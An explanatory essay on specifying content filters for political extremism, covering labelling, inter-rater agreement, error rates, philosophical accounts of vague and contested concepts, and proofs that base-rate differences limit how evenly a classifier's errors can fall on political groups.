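# Can a filter for political extremism be specified precisely, and can it be neutral?

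## What it takes to specify a content filter

Content moderation is deciding which of the posts, pictures and videos that people upload to an online service may stay there. A content filter is a procedure for making those decisions wholly or partly by software. Large services depend on filters because their users upload far more than any staff could review. Governments press these services to filter extremist material, and users and legislators press them to do it without favouring a political side. Developers of AI systems face both demands too. Meeting these demands depends first on being able to specify the filter.

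A specification is a written description of what a filter must do, complete enough for someone else to build or apply it. Such a description is hard to write for political extremism, and the easiest way to see why is to follow one post through an ordinary filter.

### One post through the filter

Suppose someone posts this on a local politics page, without naming a party: "They have had their last warning. Saturday noon, county hall. Bring rope." The writer may want to hang a banner from the balcony, hint at a lynching, or make a bad joke.

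The filter begins with policy text. The imaginary network's policy reads: "We remove content that promotes violent extremism." Somebody chose to include the word "violent", so the policy doesn't cover peaceful extremism. Real policies are much longer. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the social network Bluesky's moderation policy and 26,298 in Meta's, of which 21,288 were details of enforcement.

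Those details should include an operational definition, which names the checks a moderator uses to decide a case. *The New Governors* (Kate Klonick, 2018) describes one that Facebook once wrote for credible threats. Moderators looked for a time, a place, a method and a target, and removed any post that specified three of the four. The county hall post gives a time and a place, so it would be removed if a moderator decided either that "they" is a target or that rope is a method. The test greatly narrows what the moderator has to judge, but those two questions still require interpretation.

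The filter also needs labelled examples, which are posts that people have marked as violating or permitted so that software can learn from them. Someone has to choose the labellers and decide what to do when they disagree. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on measuring the behaviour of AI systems, lists sociolinguists, members of the groups under discussion and paid crowdworkers as candidates, each with different strengths. If two of three labellers read the rope as a noose, a majority rule records "violating" and discards the third opinion. *Case as Judge* (2026), which describes a moderation system built on a library of past decisions, uses a stricter procedure. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases over five rounds, and a random tenth of the labels went to double-blind review. A batch entered the library only once agreement passed 95%, and batches that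 fell short went back for revision. Because 95% was a condition of entry, it doesn't measure how often the moderators would have agreed without that process.

A classifier, the program trained on these examples, then scores the post from 0 to 1, say 0.62, based on how closely it resembles the examples that labellers marked as violating. Its developers chose which examples to train it on and whether it would see only the text or also the surrounding conversation. A photograph of a half-painted banner in that conversation might have changed the score. In *The impact of algorithms for online content filtering or moderation*, a study for the European Parliament, Sartor and Loreggia (2020) add that the neural networks commonly used for this work give no rationale that a person could check.

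To turn a score into a decision, the operator sets a threshold. The filter would flag the post at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.7. The policy sentence doesn't specify this number, so the choice depends on how the operator weighs missing a threat against silencing a protester. The operator also chooses whether to delete a flagged post, rank it lower, restrict it by age, or send it to human review.

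Finally, the author may appeal. Sartor and Loreggia give YouTube's figures for the first quarter of 2020: 6,111,008 videos removed, 165,941 appeals, and 41,059 videos restored after senior moderators looked again. Almost a quarter of appeals succeeded, but this isn't the error rate for all removals, because fewer than 3% were appealed and people who appeal probably have better cases than people who don't. Somebody must also tell the reviewer what to check. A reviewer who applies the four-part test to the letter could decide the rope case differently from one who asks what the policy's writers were worried about.

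Some newer systems do without a set of labelled training examples. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes moderation in which a language model receives the written policy and applies it directly. People still write the policy, choose the enforcement action and hear appeals.

### Executable, reliable, valid

People who ask whether such a filter "can be specified" may mean any of three things. One is whether a machine can execute it. The answer is yes, because any program that runs completely specifies its own behaviour. The classifier above, with its millions of numerical settings and its cut-off at 0.6, is exact, but nobody could learn what extremism is by reading it.

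Another question is whether those who apply the filter independently would reach the same decisions, which is its reliability. The last is whether those decisions match the concept people had in mind, which is its validity. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) sum up reliability and validity with two borrowed questions, "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?" They treat validity as a matter of degree that someone has to argue for.

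A list of banned words gives the same result whoever applies it, but that result can still be badly wrong. In March 2025 the US Defense Department was clearing its websites of material on diversity, equity and inclusion. Copp, Baldor and Vineys (2025), in *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge*, reported that the flagged pictures included the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. A Pentagon official told Bowman (2025), a reporter for NPR, that the review had used search terms such as "gender" and "gay", the second of which matches the aircraft's name. A department spokesman, quoted in MPR News' *The Pentagon's DEI purge* (2025), blamed "AI tools and other software" for wrongly pulling some important content.

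Most failures of validity are not obvious. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition looks reasonable, and anyone with the records can check whether a defendant meets it, but it counts false arrests and misses every crime that led to no arrest.

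A filter for extremism is also hard to specify because people disagree about what extremism means. Wallach and colleagues separate four levels: the range of meanings people attach to a word, an explicit definition, the instruments that apply the definition (guidelines, labellers, classifiers), and the resulting measurements. Whether a peaceful campaign to abolish elections counts as extremist is a dispute about the definition, which no amount of labeller training will settle. More training might settle whether labellers can recognise such a campaign from a single post, because that is a dispute about the instrument. A team that skips the explicit definition still chooses a meaning, but the choice is implicit in its labelling guidelines, where outsiders can hardly argue with it. For contested concepts, Jacobs and Wallach advise stating which understanding the instrument is meant to capture.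 This is practical but less ambitious, since a filter can then be valid for the stated definition and still miss what much of the public means by the word.

### Rules, standards and the measurement of agreement

Lawyers distinguish tightly worded rules from loosely worded standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, states in advance which facts decide a case. A standard, such as "don't drive too fast", leaves that judgement to whoever applies it. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually take more effort to write than standards but less to apply. Rules also cover some cases their drafters didn't intend to cover, and miss some that they did intend to cover.

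Facebook moved from standards to rules as it grew. Charlotte Willner, an early moderator, recalled in *The New Governors* that training before late 2008 came down mostly to "Feel bad? Take it down". Dave Willner, who wrote roughly 15,000 words in 2009 that made up most of the first long rulebook, explained that forty college students told to delete all racist speech won't agree on what is racist. He compared this to telling moderators to delete photographs of ugly clothes, which is useless, whereas telling them to delete photographs of orange hats works. Moderators will certainly apply the orange-hat rule more reliably, but its validity depends on how well orange hats stand in for ugly clothes.

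To find out how far a definition produces agreement, researchers give the same posts to several people separately and compare their decisions. The raw percentage of matching decisions flatters the definition, because two people guessing at random would match quite often. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

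Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) give a hypothetical example in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*. Two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal, and they agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so they would agree on about 52% by chance (0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55). Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

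Correcting for chance agreement matters most when the target is rare, as extremist posts are. If two moderators read the same 100 posts and flag five each, with only one post in common, they agree on 92 posts overall but on only one of the nine that either flagged. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16.

Who the raters are matters as much as the coefficient. Majumdar and colleagues report a high kappa of 0.813 for 4,000 Bluesky posts, but the two raters were co-authors of the paper and were applying all of Bluesky's categories, including pornography. The result shows that two people who work together can apply that policy consistently, but it provides little evidence about whether strangers with different politics would agree on which posts are "extremist".

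### Counting errors

A false positive is a permitted post that the filter flags, and a false negative is a violating post that it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the policy, and recall is the share of violating posts that the filter flags. The base rate is the share of all posts, or of one group's posts, that break the policy.

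Majumdar and colleagues found that 2.7% of 1,000 randomly drawn Bluesky posts were violations. In that sample, every post that Bluesky's own moderation system flagged was a violation (a precision of 1.00), but the system caught only 12% of the violations (a recall of 0.12). The best AI model they tested caught two thirds of the violations, but only 55% of the posts it flagged were violations.

High precision is hard to achieve when violations are rare. Suppose a filter catches 90% of violating posts and wrongly flags 5% of permitted ones. If 2.7% of 10,000 posts are violations, it flags 243 violating posts and about 487 permitted ones, a precision of one third. If only 0.1% are violations, the same filter flags 9 violating posts and about 500 permitted ones, and its precision drops below 2%.

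Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide for the same reason. A filter that never flagged anything would have scored 97.3% on the Bluesky sample. The European Union's Digital Services Act still requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue from the law's purpose that the word should mean precision and recall. They also point out that the Act doesn't specify which answers platforms should count as correct.

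Sartor and Loreggia note that "ground truth", the machine-learning term for the correct answers, seems to come from map-making, where a surveyor can check a map against the land. A moderator can check a decision only against other people's assessments. An extremism filter's false positive rate is therefore the rate at which it flags posts that the people who labelled the test set judged not to be extremist. If those people had a political bias, a filter with an excellent score would share it.

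### Copies, spam and extremism

Some categories are easier to specify than political extremism. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, finds copies of known images of child sexual abuse. It converts an image to grey, lays a grid over it and gives each square a number, producing a signature that remains recognizable when the picture is altered. Software compares that signature with those of images that people have already identified, which numbered about 720,000 when *The New Governors* appeared. Whether one image is a copy of another doesn't depend on anyone's politics. Spam is less precisely defined, but services block most of it automatically, and users keep reporting new examples from which the software can learn. Matching software can still make absurd errors. Sartor and Loreggia mention a musician whose ten-hour video of white noise drew five copyright claims from YouTube's matching system.

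Platforms use the same technique against terrorism. By 2020 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube shared a database of more than 200,000 signatures of violent terrorist or recruitment videos. The technique works because a person has already judged each video. A signature identifies the footage, but not whether someone reposted it to recruit, report or mourn. Sartor and Loreggia compare two cases in which the footage was similar but the purposes were opposite. In 2019 neither software nor moderators stopped the livestream of the Christchurch mosque shootings before it went online. In the other case, YouTube removed thousands of videos of atrocities in Syria that might have served as evidence of war crimes.

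Bluesky divides its labelling work in the same way. According to Majumdar and colleagues, software assigns the labels for pornography, nudity, graphic images and self-harm, while human moderators assign those for rudeness, intolerance and threats. The county hall post would go to the human moderators. Sartor and Loreggia conclude that no set of mechanical rules can settle what is acceptable on a platform, and that regulation also needs standards. Their case looks strong for extremism, because applying the label depends on what the speaker means and on how "extremism" is defined, which is disputed.

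### Four senses of "neutral"

Neutrality can mean at least four things. Neutral wording means the policy names no political side or viewpoint. Neutral application means moderators or machines treat similar cases the same way, whichever side they come from. Neutral outcome means the policy sanctions, or wrongly sanctions, each side at the same rate. Neutral justification means the reasons for the policy don't rest on any contested political view.

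A filter can easily be neutral in one sense and not in another. Suppose a network bans posts that give a time and place for an armed gathering. Each of two parties' supporters write 10,000 posts in total, of which 30 from the first party and 10 from the second break the rule, and the filter removes exactly those 40. The filter is neutral in its wording and application, but whether its outcome is neutral depends on the measure. Removal rates are unequal, because the first party loses three times as many posts. Rates of wrongful removal are equal, because neither party loses a post that followed the rule. To equalise removals, the operator would have to leave up some of the first party's violations or delete innocent posts by the second, and either would end neutral application. The justification can also be disputed. Most people accept that armed crowds are dangerous, but someone who regards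 armed assembly as a citizen's check on government will see the rule as political.

Attempts to remain impartial can also produce policies so ambiguous that moderators can't apply them consistently at scale, according to *Content Moderation Futures* (2025). For example, hardly anyone of any party would object to "We remove content that promotes violent extremism", but individual moderators would have to decide what "bring rope" means.

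## Why the word extremism resists exact definition

In many disputes about extremism, people agree on the facts and disagree about the word. More evidence would not settle these disputes the way a photograph of a half-painted banner would settle what "bring rope" meant. The word is hard to define exactly for five reasons. It has no sharp boundary. No definition can foresee every case. Political opponents dispute its proper use. Its meaning depends on distance from a mainstream that moves. And people can use the same sentence to endorse, report on, mock or condemn an extremist.

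A careful drafter can set the boundary that the word "extremism" lacks, and can define a fixed mainstream against which to judge extremism by choosing whose mainstream counts. The drafter can also list the contexts in which extremist words are acceptable, though moderators must still work out which context applies. But no drafter can foresee every case or make opponents agree on what purpose the word should serve.

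### Borderline cases

A vague word has borderline cases, which people judge differently even when they know all the facts. The usual example is "tall". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* compares two models of how people apply it. In one, everybody uses the same threshold, 180 cm, and the share of people who call a man tall jumps from none to all at that height. In the other, the threshold varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so the chance that someone calls a man of height *x* tall is

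$$P(\text{tall}) = \Phi\left(\frac{x - 180}{5}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. About 16% of judgements would then make a man of 175 cm tall, half would at 180 cm, and 84% at 185 cm.

Political speech also becomes extreme by degrees. Suppose five posts say, in turn, that the minister should resign, be driven from office, be driven out of town, be afraid to walk down the street, and get what traitors get. Hardly anyone would call the first post extremist and many would call the last one extremist, but no single step turns a moderate into an extremist.

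More evidence helps with only some of these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes absolute borderline cases from relative ones, which are borderline only under a particular way of finding out. The rope post is a relative case, because the photograph would resolve it. The fourth post about the minister might stay borderline even after a long interview with its author, in which case somebody has to decide where the line goes.

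Drafters can make that decision in advance. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 m. Facebook's old test for credible threats set a similar threshold by requiring three details out of four. Such a line will look arbitrary to anyone just on the wrong side of it, but moderators can apply it consistently.

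### Cases nobody foresaw

A sharp line helps only with the kinds of case its drafter had in mind. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann illustrated this in 1945 with the example of gold. Suppose chemists define gold by its spectrum, and then someone finds a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new sort of radiation. Past use of the word doesn't determine whether the substance is gold. Waismann called this feature of words open texture. Shapiro and Roberts quote his contrast with ordinary vagueness: "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot."

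They also borrow a less exotic example from a dictionary of philosophy. The word "mother" seemed perfectly clear until medicine made it possible for one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the child and a third to bring it up. The old usage had relied on an assumption that nobody had any reason to state.

Policies on extremism rely on such assumptions too. Suppose one bans posts "whose author intends to promote violence". An automated account set up to summarise local news then generates a call to burn down the county hall, which no human being wrote, requested or read. The drafter had assumed that posts have authors with intentions. Shapiro and Roberts write that people can decide such new cases one way or the other, give the word two senses, or coin new terms, such as "gestational mother". The platform can add a clause about automated accounts, but it will do so only after the unexpected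 case has arisen, and the clause will rest on unstated assumptions of its own.

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, described a similar problem in law, using a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is debatable whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart called the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He pointed out that doubtful cases don't come already classified, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding".

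A filter could still work without a judge. Bix, in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, reads Hart's case for judicial discretion as mainly a policy argument about how best to apply rules, rather than a deduction from the nature of words. On that reading, a platform may refuse discretion altogether, for example by adding a default rule that whatever the policy doesn't expressly ban stays up. Every post would then have a definite outcome, but the call to burn down the county hall would stay up only because nobody had thought to ban it.

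Examples may help draw boundaries where definitions can't. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) criticises Waismann for seeming to think that people draw boundaries only by defining words. A library of past decisions is another way to draw them, though it will help least with a post unlike any in the library.

Many philosophers would exempt gold from Waismann's argument because they think science can discover its boundary, and chemists now define gold by its atomic number. Extremism has no comparable property for science to discover. Shapiro and Roberts note that how people classify things depends on their purpose, as when cooks group tomatoes with lettuce and biologists group them with oranges. Similarly, a police force looking for plots and a company placing adverts could reasonably sort the same posts differently.

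### Opponents who dispute the word itself

Even people with the same purpose may disagree about what a word properly means. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagined a championship without points or judges, in which the title belongs to whichever team plays best. The game is something like skittles, and each team specialises in one aspect of bowling, such as speed, direction or spin. Each team's supporters say that its speciality is what bowling is really about. They know how the others judge and can give respectable reasons for their own view, but no general principle settles whose claim is better.

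Gallie thought that several important concepts work like this. He called them essentially contested, because using them properly involves endless dispute about their proper use. One of his examples was democracy, which can mean primarily that a majority can choose and remove governments, that all citizens have an equal chance of reaching political office, or that citizens continually take part in politics at every level. A political programme can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

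Anyone who defines extremism as opposition to democracy faces this dispute. Suppose a party campaigns to let a simple parliamentary majority overrule the constitutional court. Someone who sees democracy as majority power will call this a democratic reform, while someone who cares more about the equal standing of minorities may call it extremism. Better drafting can make clear which view a policy adopts, but people who hold the other view will have a fair complaint that the policy isn't neutral.

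Extremism fits Gallie's account only loosely. His first condition is that the concept credits someone with a "valued achievement", and "extremist" is usually an insult. But Martin Luther King wrote in 1963 that he had come to take some satisfaction in the label, and Barry Goldwater told the Republican convention a year later that "extremism in the defense of liberty is no vice". Both remarks were striking because audiences expected the two men to reject extremism.

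A more serious difficulty comes from two further conditions, which Gallie added to separate essentially contested concepts from confused ones. All sides must acknowledge some original model, and it must be plausible that their rivalry helps to sustain or develop what the model achieved. Nazism might serve as a negative model, since nearly everyone calls it extremist, though they disagree about whether its violence, its racism or its contempt for parliament made it so. But it's hard to see what people develop by arguing over who is an extremist. Gallie wasn't sure even about democracy, and wondered whether the rivalry over that word mostly intensifies existing conflicts.

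The word "extremism" may be at least partly confused, lumping together violent methods, hatred of a group, the wish to abolish elections and plain unpopularity. If so, drafters could write a separate policy for each. Some disputes would end once people saw that they had been talking about different things, though the dispute over the court would not.

Karklina (2022), writing about human dignity, warns that scholars' use of Gallie's idea has "run wild", a phrase borrowed from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. The label "essentially contested" is tempting because it relieves people of the pressure to define their terms. A platform could use it as an excuse for not defining extremism.

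### A mainstream that moves

In its most literal sense, "extreme" means far from ordinary opinion, so measuring it requires knowing what ordinary opinion is. On a scale from 0 to 10, a post's extremity would be |*x* − *m*|, where *x* is the view it expresses and *m* is the mainstream view. The same post can get different scores in different countries because *m* varies. For example, the opinion that ordinary citizens should be free to carry handguns is common in the United States and rare in Britain.

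What counts as extremism also changes over time. In 1913 the suffragettes of the Women's Social and Political Union smashed windows, burned empty buildings and planted bombs, including one in an unfinished house meant for David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer. Parliament gave women the vote on equal terms with men in 1928. Two years later Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, unveiled a statue of the Union's leader, Emmeline Pankhurst, next to Parliament.

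Hardly anyone now opposes the suffragettes' goal of votes for women, but their arson is no more acceptable than it was. The goal was already fairly close to the mainstream by 1913. Most of the MPs who voted on a limited women's suffrage bill at its second reading in 1910 had supported it, and peaceful campaigners wanted much the same thing as Pankhurst. The suffragettes' methods were far from the mainstream, so a moderator measuring extremity at the time would have had to say whether to measure goals or methods.

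The African National Congress (ANC) is a harder case. South Africa's government banned it in 1960, and its armed wing began a sabotage campaign the next year. Margaret Thatcher called it a typical terrorist organisation in 1987. The ANC won almost 63% of the vote in 1994, at the first election open to adults of every race, yet its members still needed special waivers to enter the United States until 2008. Opinion of the ANC changed over time, but its distance from the mainstream also depended on whose views were counted. Under apartheid it was far from the opinion of the white electorate and probably quite near that of the population as a whole, most of whom couldn't vote.

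A drafter can fix all this by naming a population, a date and a survey, so that a computer could calculate each score. The scores may still be strange. If half a country stands at 2 and the other half at 8, the average is 5, where nobody stands, and every citizen is equally extreme. Distance alone can also pick out the wrong people. The Amish way of life is far from the mainstream, but few would call the Amish extremists. A filter built on distance also favours existing opinion over every proposal to change it. Its wording would be neutral, but only someone who thought existing opinion deserved that protection could accept the reasons for using the filter.

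### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. A person who writes that Saturday is a busy day uses the word, while a person who writes that "Saturday" has eight letters mentions it. Political speech is full of mentions. Suppose a marcher posts "Hang the traitors" before a rally. A journalist quotes it in a report, a comedian puts it under a photograph of the judges at a village cake competition, and an opponent reposts it to show what the marchers are like. A filter that searches for those three words would flag all four posts.

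The writer's attitude to a slogan is what matters, and it may not be stated anywhere in the text. Quotation marks are not a reliable sign of it, because a person can quote a slogan to endorse it ("as a great man once said"), and people who condemn slogans often leave the marks off.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, raised the corresponding objection to Hart's park example. Suppose people want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, explains why this goes deeper than the puzzle about roller skates. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, so it should fall in the rule's core, but Fuller claimed that nobody can tell whether the rule covers it without asking what the rule is for. A museum that posts a Nazi recruiting poster is in roughly the same position. Even the most blatant extremist material, which should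 be the easy case, depends on context.

Slang makes the problem harder because outsiders may not understand it. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied the language of Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist one. On Incels, advice to "gymcel to looksmaxx" means only to exercise to look better. "Going ER" means committing a mass murder of women, though an outsider might think it means going to hospital. The researchers asked Llama 3.3, a language model from late 2024, to define terms from the Incels forum. It defined 44.7% correctly without context and 90.3% correctly when given ten posts containing the term.

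Policy writers can help here by listing permitted purposes, such as news reporting, satire and condemnation, and by specifying how much of the surrounding conversation a moderator must read. These rules make the question precise, but to answer it, the moderator still needs evidence about what a stranger meant.

### What exact rules gain and lose

Lawyers may think this overstates the problem. Law has always used vague terms, such as "dangerous" driving in statutes and "reasonable" notice in contracts, and people mostly comply. Hart himself thought some of his colleagues exaggerated the uncertainty. According to a summary of his reply in course notes from Pomona College, doubt about some applications of a law doesn't make the law doubtful in general, and most laws are clear enough to follow fairly easily. Much extremist speech is also clear enough to recognise easily, such as a post urging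 readers to murder members of a named minority.

But courts give reasons, hear appeals and slowly build precedents for the unclear cases, and sometimes strike down a law as too vague. A platform has less time. If 1% of a million daily posts are borderline, its moderators face 10,000 such decisions every day. Hart also accepted that "some concept of what the law ought to be" seems to make a decision in the penumbra sound. For a park rule, that concept is a view about quiet and safety, but for extremism it is a political view, and moderators' political views differ. An operator who keeps the vague word gives moderators room to capture what the public means by it, but their decisions will be less reliable, and their errors may follow their politics.

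Stipulating a definition avoids much of this. A tax authority can define a small business by its turnover, whether or not the owner considers it small. De Kock and colleagues, who say that unclear definitions make data hard to label, stipulate that extremism means ideologies promoting violence against an out-group. Gallie also allowed that disputants might adopt a proposed meaning simply to stop arguing. A stipulated definition can be as exact as its author likes, whatever anyone else means by the word. But in practice it will be no more exact than its least exact term, a point Shapiro and Roberts draw from Waismann's work on another definition, and "promoting" is open to a wide range of interpretations.

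Up to a point, tighter drafting improves validity along with reliability. If two moderators disagree about whether a post breaks the policy, one of them must be wrong, so removing careless disagreement removes errors. Drafters start to lose validity as they gain reliability when they replace extremism with something easier to check. Suppose a panel of citizens from all parties would call 20 of 1,000 posts extremist. A list of banned slogans might remove the same 25 posts whoever applies it, but catch only 8 of the panel's 20. Moderators told simply to remove extremist posts might each catch 14 of the 20, but not the same 14.

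*IYKYK* used a question that is easier to check. It asked annotators, sociologists who study these forums, whether seeing a word in a neutral setting would make them more inclined to think its user belonged to the forum. Agreement was high in pilot rounds on 50 words per forum, with kappas of 0.76 and 0.79. The question suited the researchers, who wanted a dictionary of in-group language, but it would be a poor test of extremism because a word for going to the gym can pass.

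The most promising stipulation is to tie extremism to violence. The filter would then exclude peacefully held views, however unpopular, on the constitutional court dispute, monarchy, immigration or any other subject. People of most parties condemn political murder. The test also stays the same when mainstream opinion changes. For example, the suffragettes' arson counts as violent today, just as it did in 1913.

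A filter that defines extremism as advocacy of violence would remove a post saying that Nelson Mandela was right to take up arms, and also a senator's post calling for air strikes on an enemy. Few people want either removed. The drafter can limit the ban to unlawful violence, but then governments decide what counts, and the apartheid government had made the ANC's armed campaign unlawful. Limiting it to unjustified violence would allow the post about Mandela, but someone would then have to decide which violence is justified, which is itself a political argument. The filter would also allow a peaceful campaign to take the vote away from a religious minority, though many people would consider that clearly extremist. An operator may reasonably accept these results to get a more consistent rule, but it should then describe the filter as one for advocacy of violence.

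Kaplow argues that whether an exact rule is worth the effort depends largely on how often a situation recurs. If a rule takes *F* more hours to write than a standard and saves *s* hours on each of *n* decisions, it saves time overall when *n* × *s* exceeds *F*. For example, a rule that takes an extra 2,000 hours to draft and saves two minutes per decision breaks even after 60,000 decisions. YouTube was removing about 67,000 videos a day in early 2020, so a rule like this that applied to all of them would have broken even within a day.

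Rules need not be crude, either. Kaplow treats the choice between simple and complex laws as separate from the choice between rules and standards. A complex rule can make exceptions for museums, journalists and comedians if its drafter anticipates them.

This favours rules for common and stable kinds of post, such as threats with a time and a place, and standards for rare or novel ones, where drafters would spend hours on a rule and seldom use it. Extremist slang is common but unstable. De Kock and colleagues' annotators confirmed 1,401 in-group words on Incels, and 570 of them contained one of seven fragments, such as "-cel", from which users keep making new words. A list of the words would soon be out of date, and a ban on "-cel" would also catch "parcel" and "cancel". Each time the slang changes, the drafters have to revise the rule, and the work is worthwhile only if the revised rule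 is used in enough decisions before the next change.

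## What can be proved about neutral classifiers

Suppose a platform defines extremism in a way every party accepts, and its labellers never make a mistake. The filter it uses to find extremist posts would still make errors, and arithmetic alone limits how evenly those errors can fall on two political groups. Researchers worked out these limits during a dispute over American criminal courts.

### Equal precision, unequal errors

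In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a news organisation, examined COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both races, because similar shares of the black and white defendants who received it reoffended. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings could be right. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because those rates were so far apart, a program whose high-risk ratings were correct equally often for both races could not avoid some gap between their error rates.

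The proof needs only counting, so it works for posts too. Suppose a group writes *N* posts and a share *p* of them, the base rate, break the policy. The filter catches a share *d* of those, its detection rate (another name for recall), so it correctly flags *Npd* posts. If its precision is *v*, these correct flags are a share *v* of all its flags. It therefore flags *Npd*/*v* posts altogether, of which *Npd*(1 − *v*)/*v* are mistakes. The group wrote *N*(1 − *p*) permitted posts, and dividing the mistakes by that number gives the false positive rate:

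$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times d$$

The identity holds however the filter works, whether it is a neural network, a list of banned words or a team of moderators. If precision and detection are the same for two groups, their false positive rates can differ only through *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds that a post breaks the policy. If the filter wrongly flags any posts, the group with the higher base rate will therefore have the higher false positive rate.

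Suppose party A's supporters write a million posts, 2% of which break the policy, and party B's supporters write another million, 1% of which break it. The filter has 80% precision and 80% detection for both parties. The last column shows what happens if the platform gives party B the same false positive rate as party A.

| | Party A | Party B | Party B, equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
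| Permitted posts | 980,000 | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 16,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 4,000 | 2,000 | 4,041 |
| False positive rate | 0.41% | 0.20% | 0.41% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 66% |

Before the change, party A's supporters can correctly complain that their permitted posts are twice as likely as party B's to be flagged. Party B's supporters can correctly answer that four out of five flags are right for both parties. After the change, the filter wrongly flags another 2,041 of party B's posts and restores none of party A's.

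In practice the platform would make the change by lowering the threshold for party B, which would also catch some more real violations. This wouldn't help much, because even if the filter caught all 10,000 violating posts from party B, its precision for that party would be only 71%.

The platform could instead keep precision equal and bring party A's false positive rate down to party B's. It would then detect about 40% of party A's violating posts and leave up more than 12,000 of the 20,000. Chouldechova similarly found that equalising the false positive rates at equal precision in the COMPAS data would have meant missing around 70% of the black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova therefore suggests that letting precision differ may be better, at least in some cases, for example by using a separate cut-off for each group.

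Separate cut-offs are awkward for a political filter because they achieve a neutral outcome by treating the two parties' supporters differently. If the threshold were 0.6 for party A and 0.5 for party B, the filter would flag a post scoring 0.58 only if a supporter of party B had written it. The platform would also have to keep a record of its users' politics.

### The same problem with scores

A platform might hope to avoid this by publishing scores and leaving the yes-or-no decisions to somebody else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem that closes off most of that hope. They consider scores that estimate the probability that a case is positive, which here means that a post breaks the policy, and they ask for three things:

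- Calibration within groups: of each party's posts that score 0.6, 60% really break the policy, and so on for every other score.
- Balance for permitted posts: the average score of a permitted post, *x*, is the same for both parties.
- Balance for violating posts: the average score of a violating post, *y*, is the same for both parties.

Their proof is short. If 100 posts score 0.6 each, the scores add up to 60, and calibration means that 60 of the posts break the policy. Over a whole group, then, the scores must add up to the number of violating posts. Dividing by the number of posts in the group gives

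$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p$$

For party A, with a base rate of 2%, this gives *x* = (1 − *y*)/49. For party B, with a base rate of 1%, it gives *x* = (1 − *y*)/99. Both equations can hold only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0. Every violating post must then score 1 and every permitted post 0, which is perfect prediction.

So the three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Perfect prediction isn't possible for a concept as vague as extremism. Equal base rates would make the conditions compatible, but a filter that met them could still be useless. If 1% of each party's posts broke the policy, software that gave every post a score of 0.01 would satisfy all three conditions without telling any post apart from another. Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that their result doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the software with human judges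 wouldn't avoid the problem.

A filter that only makes yes-or-no decisions is slightly less constrained. If its precision is 100%, the identity gives a false positive rate of zero for both parties whatever their base rates, and the filter can miss the same share of each party's violations. Bluesky's moderation system had 100% precision in the sample described earlier, but it caught only 12% of violations. An operator can therefore treat both parties equally on all these measures by acting only in the most blatant cases, if it is willing to leave most violations up.

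### How much room is left

These results concern exact equality, which few people need. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell and Bynum, 2023) found, in experiments on five real datasets, that if a small margin of error is allowed, many models have roughly equal precision, false positive rates and false negative rates across groups, even when base rates differ moderately.

How far this helps a platform depends on how it measures the margin. In the example, the false positive rates differ by only 0.2 percentage points, which would pass almost any tolerance stated in points. But one rate is double the other. Someone in party A can expect to lose one permitted post in every 245, and someone in party B one in every 495. Extremist posts are rare, so gaps between false positive rates will often be small in points but large as ratios. The difference in points is a better guide to how much harm the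 filter does, but a platform accused of political bias will have to explain the ratio, because it better shows how the parties compare.

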